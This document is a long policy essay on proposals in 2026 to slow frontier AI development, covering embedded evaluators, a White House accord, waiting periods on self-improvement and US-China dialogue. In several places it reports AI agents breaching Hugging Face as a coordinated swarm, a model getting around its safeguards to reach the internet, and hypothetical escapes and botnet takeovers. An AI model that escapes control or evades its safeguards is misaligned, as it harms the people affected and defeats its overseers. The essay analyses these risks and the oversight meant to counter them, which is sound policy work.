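On 12 September, days after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Amodei published a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the Hugging Face breach, which he saw as a warning for the whole industry. He wrote that the agents had behaved like a devoted collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

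That forecast is one person's worry, and Amodei offered no calculation for it. But he clearly meant it to set the timetable, and that schedule leaves no time to wait for a treaty, because even the fastest part of the INF negotiations took 16 months.

He also explained why he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when a Future of Life Institute letter asked for one. Researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time, because models then couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is reasonable for alignment research, but it doesn't address the letter's other purpose, which was to write shared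 safety rules.

The plan has three steps, which Amodei said need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, continuous access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

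For the third step, Amodei described several levels of agreement, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have governments agree to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared this to treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. A cap is closer to what he wanted than the INF Treaty's outright ban, since he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

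### What embedded evaluators could check

Amodei said the first step was the key to verifying any promise about pace. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models still in training. The idea comes from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

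Evaluators could fill the worst gap in the other verification methods. Satellites and power meters can't detect whether a model is improving its developer's training code, but evaluators who attend the meetings and read the logs might find out. They would also see models that a lab never releases.

But a lab's rivals need to believe what evaluators report about it. They can hardly rely on evidence they aren't allowed to read, such as the parts Anthropic redacted from METR's autumn assessment. One solution would be for the same organisation to work inside every lab and tell the other labs only whether each was keeping its promises. This would be close to the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett favoured.

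Until a government requires outside evaluators, a lab can also revoke their access. Amodei wanted governments to require them at every frontier company.

### Who agreed, and to what?

Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei that development should slow, according to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* by Connor Martin, a CFR fellow who used to review foreign investments at the US Treasury. Martin thought the industry preferred "pacing" to a pause out of fatalism. People who believe that someone will eventually build the technology may see an indefinite pause as pointless but still think a delay to get the safeguards right is worthwhile.

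Rival companies agreed to much less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and by the end of November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. OpenAI also put off going public that year while it continued its safety work. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Hassabis and Musk backed the direction of the essay, but this support commits their companies to very little.

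Only the second step would slow progress, and none of the companies did more than make a statement about it. None named a rate of progress it would stay below or said how to measure one. Antitrust law gave them an excuse, but any of them could have published a limit for itself.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed with the call, according to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing power, so a scheme that tracked chips would be much harder to set up without its help.

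### How Washington stopped two models

The US government had begun acting on its own before the June report. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order on early government access to new models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported eight days later that Amodei wanted him to go further and make testing compulsory. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Amodei argued for this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

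Two days after that, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from using Anthropic's newest models. Froman explains that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone for several weeks. Officials later decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers.

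These were the first times the government had held back a frontier model, and they show that it could do so within days. But the government restricted who could use the models and did not aim to slow their development. The ban on foreign employees probably hindered Anthropic's research, though only as a side effect.

Observers disagreed about why the government had acted. Froman lists three explanations. Anthropic may have shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission. The order may have been a continuation of the company's dispute with the Pentagon over using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Or officials may have been alarmed that outside researchers had got around the model's safeguards.

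The Commerce order settled who decides on a stop, at least for American companies, but not what would trigger or end one. If a lab doesn't know what it did wrong, neither it nor its competitors can adjust their behaviour. Froman concluded that without a proper law, the government could regulate AI only through "ad hoc legal contortions".

### From "panic" to an accord

The September calls for a slowdown met resistance in Washington. The industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence", according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints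 AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, adopt technical safety controls, and have an independent board committee review its compliance. Amodei welcomed the Accord, saying it advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

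The Accord is voluntary, and at first it had no deadlines. The news site Semafor called it "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). In early December VandeHei and Allen still found no new laws and "no real enforcement". Froman's June complaint about governing without a legal framework also applies to the Accord. The government had previously stopped models without publishing any rules, and it had no power to enforce the promises it later published.

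None of the four promises would slow development or track chips. They might still help with verification later, since a lab that already has an outside auditor and an internal safety team will find it easier to prove its claims to a regulator. Microsoft isn't among the six companies that made them, although its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in December that there was "no path forward without regulation".

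A government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the Accord. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, is one of its vice chairs. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and told the labs to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Later that month, Washington was "losing patience with AI leaders", according to Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*.

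### What Amodei asked Congress for

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, this time with an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- A company would assess a model's risks when it starts training the model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
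- The government, or testers it licenses, would test models and could block both their release and their internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each lab.
- A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- The government would block the training or use of a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

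The second and fifth principles go further than anything Amodei had asked for in June, because they would let someone outside the company stop a training run. Together they roughly answer the questions Favaro and Clark had left open. A capability threshold would trigger a stop, better safety would end it, and the government would decide. But Congress would still have to set the thresholds and define what counts as a matching gain in safety, and the law would bind only companies under US jurisdiction.

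Amodei also wrote that he considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His view seems to conflict with the June report, in which Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The two positions are compatible if blocking one dangerous model doesn't count as pausing AI development. Even so, Anthropic no longer described a pause as something the world might need and was now asking for a limit on the pace of development.

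### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

The waiting period is the most original of the five principles, and the easiest to analyse. During the wait, a lab keeps doing research with its old model. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast, and the law requires a wait of *w* days. The wait then delays the next model by

delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

as long as the lab can't finish the next model during the wait. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait costs 30 days and a 90-day wait costs 45. If the next model would otherwise have taken six months, that is a slowdown of roughly 17% to 25%.

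The wait has a much bigger effect if self-improvement speeds up sharply. Suppose the next model needs 360 days of research at the old speed, and the new model works ten times as fast. The lab would finish in 36 days without a wait, but would need 117 with a 90-day wait. However fast the models became, a lab in this position could produce at most about four generations a year. This seems a sensible design for a speed limit, because it would barely affect gradual progress but would rule out an explosion.

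Anthropic said it would test a 14-day version on itself. This is much weaker than the difference in days suggests, because a lab could in principle still go through 26 generations a year. The 50 generations in Clark's example of compounding alignment errors would take at least twelve years with a 90-day wait, but could take less than two with a 14-day wait. The trial is still worth running because it will show whether a company can keep such a rule.

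Keeping it may be difficult. The legal version would apply only to a "significantly" more capable model, so a lab could improve its models in many steps, each too small to count. Anthropic's trial also lets safety and security staff use the new model immediately. This addresses OpenAI's concern that alignment research needs automated help, but someone would have to judge which research is about safety. For example, a better way of getting models to follow instructions makes them both safer and more useful. Embedded evaluators are the only people outside the company who could plausibly make that judgement.

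### Anthropic's other steps, and its rivals'

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft, and would extend the delay if progress was too slow, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

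Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If time horizons double every four months, falling six weeks behind would leave a lab's models with horizons about a fifth shorter than they would otherwise have, a difference that competitors could notice but customers might not.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). All these steps are voluntary. Amodei described them as experiments, so Anthropic can end any of them without breaking a promise.

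OpenAI published its own essay the same day, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A lab would have to prove that its safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond human understanding. This is a broader reason for a limit than Anthropic's, since it doesn't depend on alignment failing. In September OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models, after one got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

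Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on keeping humans in control of AI. Three leading labs had therefore asked for limits on the same day, but each asked for a different one.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write rules that protect it from competition. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a big lab with one family of models can absorb, but that they would be unworkable for the many small custom models businesses are starting to use.

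Sacks is right about fixed costs. If compliance cost $50 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion and half the revenue of one earning $100 million. But Amodei's rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so most small custom models would be exempt. The objection is stronger for a start-up catching up with the leaders, because it would take on the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

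Exempting smaller developers weakens the charge of regulatory capture, but it also makes the rules less effective at stopping careless developers from catching up. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

A better way to test the charge would be to ask whether Anthropic would accept a law under which the government paid for the evaluators and tests. Such a law would remove most of the cost to newcomers and keep the safety benefit. Sacks's only alternative for handling the risks was to leave them to the developers, who were by then asking for someone else to set limits.

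The politics may also change. Parekh notes in a second article that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions. A bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum requirements and let states go further.

### The December deadlines

On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and set the Accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. The controls are meant to monitor alignment and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The summer's break-ins closely fit that description.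 Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to convene their board committees by the same date.

The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But the promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Each company also hires its own auditor. A company could therefore meet every deadline and keep developing its models as fast as before.

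| Condition in the June report | What existed in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier take part | Six companies had signed the Accord, which doesn't limit development. OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused or delayed some training, separately. |
| The labs are in more than one country | All six signatories were American. The White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. |
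| They stop under the same conditions | The Accord's deadlines were the same for all six, but no shared rule said when to slow or stop. |
| Each can verify that the others have stopped | No lab could check another. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had promised to have them. |

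## Could China be part of it?

The June report never mentions China, as Goldstein complained. Anthropic wrote that a pause would have to include well-resourced labs "in multiple countries", but did not name them. Three weeks earlier, the company had published *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China. *2028* describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented labs pursuing frontier AI. If that is right, a pause that meets the June report's conditions has to include Chinese labs.

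### What Anthropic wants from the race

Anthropic published the May paper while Donald Trump was in Beijing for talks with Xi Jinping. The company expects AI systems that can transform the economy and society to exist by 2028, and the paper describes two versions of that year. In one, the United States has tightened its limits on AI chip sales to China and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models, so democracies set the rules for the technology. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese labs have caught up or moved ahead.

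The company wants to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best models for automated repression and military advantage. It also thinks a close race would be bad for safety, because labs in both countries would rush out models without proper testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

Anthropic argues that Chinese labs are less careful, noting that only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results by 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results are about misuse by customers, so they are weaker evidence of how a Chinese lab would handle a model that was improving itself.

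Within a week of the June report, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that democracies form a coalition to share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny both to adversaries. He wants membership to become steadily more attractive and staying outside less so. Ideally the whole world would join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, a condition the Chinese government is unlikely to accept. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan as an alliance of democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies.

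By September, Amodei wanted democracies both to keep their export controls and to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they could verify those governments' compliance.

### Do the two positions conflict?

A pause would keep countries in their current order, so China would have to accept second place in a technology that Amodei considers decisive. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A Chinese official who believed him would have good reason to refuse a pause until China had caught up.

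Export controls also make verification harder. Most proposals for checking a pause start with a register of chips, so China would have to declare its stock, including any chips it had obtained illegally, to the governments trying to cut off its supply. Controls also give China a reason to make more chips in its own factories, which foreign inspectors could monitor only with Beijing's permission.

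Anthropic replies that talks on safety are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large lead. This makes sense for the American side, but it doesn't explain why China would sign an agreement. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, Washington could accept a six-month pause even if it wasn't sure that China had stopped, because the pause would use up only a quarter to half of that lead. A large lead would also reduce the pressure to rush.

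*Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, disputes the paper's urgency. It points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, while the new paper gives 2028. If the deadline keeps moving, there is less reason to treat the next two years as the only chance to win. But the delay is fairly small, and evidence of faster AI research has since made Anthropic's timetable more plausible than it was in May.

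### How far behind is China?

China is far behind in computing power and much closer in the quality of its models.

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At that ratio, a training run that takes 90 days on Colossus 2 would take about three and a half years at Horinger. A Chinese developer could shorten that time by combining several sites or using foreign chips.

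China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The May paper cites an analysis of the two companies' plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The gap between models is much smaller. In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best models available to the public. In June Clark estimated the gap at six to twelve months.

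These estimates measure different things. Raschka compared released models, but American labs have stronger unreleased ones, so his method may make China look closer to the US than it is. But Anthropic reports that Chinese labs also seem to be starting to keep their best models to themselves. If so, China can do more than its best downloadable model shows.

Anthropic attributes China's progress to talented researchers, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation, in which a lab trains its model on answers collected from a better one. This explanation weakens the company's case against stopping first. If Chinese labs keep up largely by copying, an American pause would soon leave them with nothing new to copy. They could close the remaining gap, but to get ahead they would have to do original research with far less computing power.

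That makes a pause of a few months less risky than the June report implies. A pause of several years would be riskier, because Huawei would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding ways to do more with them.

### Models that anyone can download

Most American frontier models run on their developers' computers, and customers use them over the internet. Many Chinese labs instead publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can run the models, train them further or remove their safeguards.

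A lab that agrees to a pause can stop serving a model on its own machines, but it can't recall copies that thousands of people already have. Each published model also gives a secret project a better starting point, and further training can take so few chips that inspectors would be unlikely to find them.

Suppose the American labs paused for six months while a Chinese lab kept improving and publishing its models at the usual pace. If the Chinese lab started three months behind, then halfway through the pause anyone could download a model as good as the best American ones. The American labs would then start losing customers to a free competitor, and every further month would make it harder for them to keep their promise to pause.

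Open weights have some advantages too. Chinese developers promote them partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify the models for defensive work, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Outsiders can also test a published model without relying on its developer's claims.

An agreement could let labs keep publishing models below a certain level of ability but forbid them from publishing more capable ones. Beijing might resist even this, because cheap models that other countries can run themselves help Chinese technology spread.

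### How Chinese sources responded

On 17 June, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a commentary on the June report. They inferred from the condition about "multiple countries" that both the United States and China would have to take part, and doubted that either would. In their view, no state wants to restrict its own capabilities, and governments' priorities increasingly determine how fast companies develop AI.

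They also distrusted Anthropic itself. In its commentary, Fudan University noted that Anthropic was calling for a global pause while reportedly helping the National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations. Anthropic refuses to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but Fudan argued that these limits mainly protect people in the United States and leave foreign intelligence work largely unrestricted.

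The commentary's most practical objection is secrecy. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified military networks. Chinese negotiators would surely ask whether inspectors could see what those networks were doing, and American negotiators would ask the same about China's. The objection that thousands of start-ups and universities also develop AI is less serious, at least for a limit on the largest training runs, because very few of them have enough chips for such a run.

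Academics hold this view, but official statements also put development alongside safety. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control. It also opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains, which is more or less what Amodei's coalition would do.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. A year later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, as Asia Times reported. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) discusses the conference alongside that summer's other meetings on AI governance.

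Xi's government is therefore willing to join international bodies, and would like to lead one. None of these proposals would slow frontier development.

The clearest Chinese warning about losing control of AI came on 16 November in an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

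Goldstein had written in June that China's interest in safeguards was largely a way to reduce America's advantage. The Qiushi essay is some evidence against this, because someone trying to slow down American companies would probably not publish in a journal written mainly for Party officials.

Chinese companies seem less worried than Anthropic. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, these companies seem to take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond it. If so, they have less reason to fear their own models or to want a pause.

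### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi and Trump met three times in 2026 before December, and each meeting produced something on AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the first visit, in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The two leaders agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

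The second meeting, in Washington, began in earnest on 24 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing. Four days earlier, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips. By the end of the summit, both governments had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold their next round of dialogue by November.

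The two governments did not even agree on a name for their dialogue. The White House announced it as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had adopted the term. The Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" in its own account, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what it would tell the other. The summer's break-ins suggest why the channel could be useful. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might reasonably think the attack was deliberate, and a quick message from Washington could stop them from retaliating.

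A hotline is much less useful for verifying a pause, because each side chooses what to report. It also works only if the responsible government knows about the incident. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the victim noticed before OpenAI did.

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, still saw value in regular contact between officials because it could make relations depend less on the two leaders getting along.

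The third meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) shows that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development.

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). But the next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

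Keeping humans involved in military decisions resembles the easiest agreement Amodei had described, a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses. Sharing test methods is a small step towards the next level, where governments would agree to test models before release. A limit on self-improvement was not on the agenda.

The argument over chips continued throughout, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that it was still unresolved after the third meeting.

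### Could Washington prepare the ground for a deal?

Chris McGuire thinks an agreement to limit AI development is "exceedingly unlikely" for now, but that the United States can make it more likely. He led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations published his article, *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, on the day of the Washington summit.

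McGuire bases his argument on the history of nuclear treaties. He says every past agreement between two countries to limit strategic weapons fits one of two patterns. In most cases, the two sides were already roughly equal and the treaty kept them that way. SALT I, for example, froze missile numbers in 1972, when the Soviet Union had more missiles, but left the United States free to put more warheads on each of its own.

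In the other cases, one side accepted a bad deal because it had concluded it couldn't win. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to give up 825 launchers and the United States only 283, and it didn't cover missiles on ships and aircraft, where the Americans were ahead. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted this because he had decided his country could no longer afford the arms race.

Neither pattern fits AI today. McGuire puts American labs six months to a year ahead, so the two countries aren't equal, and China still believes it can win. Both governments care about the dangers, but they care more about leading. He concludes that Washington must first convince Beijing that China can't catch up.

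This gives China a reason to sign, which Anthropic's paper does not do. In the compliance model, the trailing party kept to a pause only if inspectors had at least a 60% chance of catching any cheating in time. If that party stops believing it can win, its gain from cheating might fall from 10 to 4. With the other values unchanged, the required chance would then drop to (4 − 1) / (4 + 5), or about 33%.

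The difficulty is time, because Gorbachev reached his conclusion about four decades into the arms race, and Clark thinks a model may be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The three-month gap between released models also gives Chinese leaders little reason to despair of catching up. The gap in computing power might eventually persuade them that they can't, but only if they expect the export controls to last.

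China's government may well conclude that it can bargain away US chip export controls, because Washington has loosened and tightened them around summits. Soon after the Beijing summit in May, Washington reportedly cleared sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to about ten major buyers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan*. In November it tightened its limits on chip exports again just before the leaders met in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

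A country that thinks it is losing could also steal a leading model's weights, which would wipe out much of the lead at once. And trying to convince Beijing that it has lost could worsen the rivalry. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not use it as an excuse to entrench American labs or escalate the rivalry with China. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked its experts in September to assess the companies' new commitments, in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

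McGuire's history may also be a poor guide to the danger of misaligned AI. His examples are a handful of treaties, nearly all between the same two countries, that limited weapons their owners expected to control. A misaligned model, by contrast, could escape control and do its first damage in the country that built it. A government that feared this enough might accept limits even while it was behind. The Qiushi essay suggests that some people in the Chinese Communist Party have begun to take the danger seriously, though neither Beijing nor Washington has yet offered to slow down because of it.

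## Was the call sincere, self-interested or both?

Many people in the United States shared the Fudan researchers' distrust of Anthropic. The June report came out three days after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and just over three months after it withdrew its promise to pause if its safety work fell behind. The company later slowed some of its work, a real sacrifice that is hard to explain if the call was only advertising. But the call required no sacrifice in June, and there is little sign that Anthropic has kept the specific promises it made alongside it.

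### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first rules for handling dangerous models, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set out rising safety levels, each with its own safeguards. The company committed to pause scaling, or delay new models, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the relevant level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, it called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy and stressed that it was acting unilaterally.

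Anthropic dropped the commitment in a rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Jared Kaplan's reason was that stopping alone would help nobody.

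Anthropic (2026) explained the change at greater length in the post announcing it. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Washington had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to build some safeguards for the most capable models. For example, the think tank RAND had judged its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and thought meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

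These difficulties are real, but a binding promise is meant to withstand difficulties like them. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that a board member defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to change course later.

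The timing is the most suspicious part. One threshold in the February policy is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By November, Anthropic had warned in the public filing for its share sale that it "may imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress, as Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) points out. Under the old rules, reaching a higher threshold could have forced a pause. Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise to pause a few months before it might have had to keep it, and it said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching those levels.

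GovAI thought it was better for the company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

 

Openly retreating from a promise is better than quietly breaking it, but if Anthropic had kept the promise in place, breaking it would at least have forced the company to explain itself at the moment of danger. The new rules are also easy to change. Anthropic's policy had already reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

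### The share sale

In late May, Anthropic closed a $65 billion funding round at a $965 billion valuation, which made it worth more than OpenAI. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on Monday 1 June, three days before the June report came out (The Irish Times, 2026). It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic was also encouraging people to use its models more, and raised the weekly limits on its coding tool by 50% for paying subscribers until mid-July.

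The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* lists these events and offers two readings. Both labs may believe the risks are real and want rules that would also bind their competitors. Or the warnings may be reputational insurance, since the labs give up nothing by calling for international coordination and the call obliges nobody to slow down.

The dates look bad, but they are weak evidence of whether the call was sincere or self-interested. A company that thought it could make AI safer only by staying at the frontier would also need enormous sums for compute and release strong models to pay for it. Anthropic's decision to go ahead with its listing is slightly better evidence, because OpenAI postponed its own that year.

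### What the critics think Anthropic wanted

Noah Giansiracusa, the mathematician who doubted the June report's evidence, also doubted Anthropic's motive. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," he told Scientific American, adding that Amodei seemed to want to keep going at full speed. Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance", partly because he thought Elon Musk would never agree to one. But Musk endorsed Amodei's call three months later.

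Some sceptics see the warnings as advertising, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. Others suspect Anthropic of wanting to freeze a race it was winning. These theories are hard to reconcile, because freezing the race requires a pause. Advertising works best without one, since the company can benefit from the attention while it keeps selling better models. The June conditions were so hard to meet that advertising is the more plausible motive of the two.

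Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed a way for Anthropic to prove it was serious, in posts that Willison (2026) quoted the day after Fable 5 came out. The lab with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier AI research, and would give everyone else access to it. Howard thought that the frontier then couldn't advance, by definition. He objected that Anthropic was doing the opposite, using its top model for its own research while hindering others who tried. (Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself. His complaint is that people who do want one should start with their own lab.)

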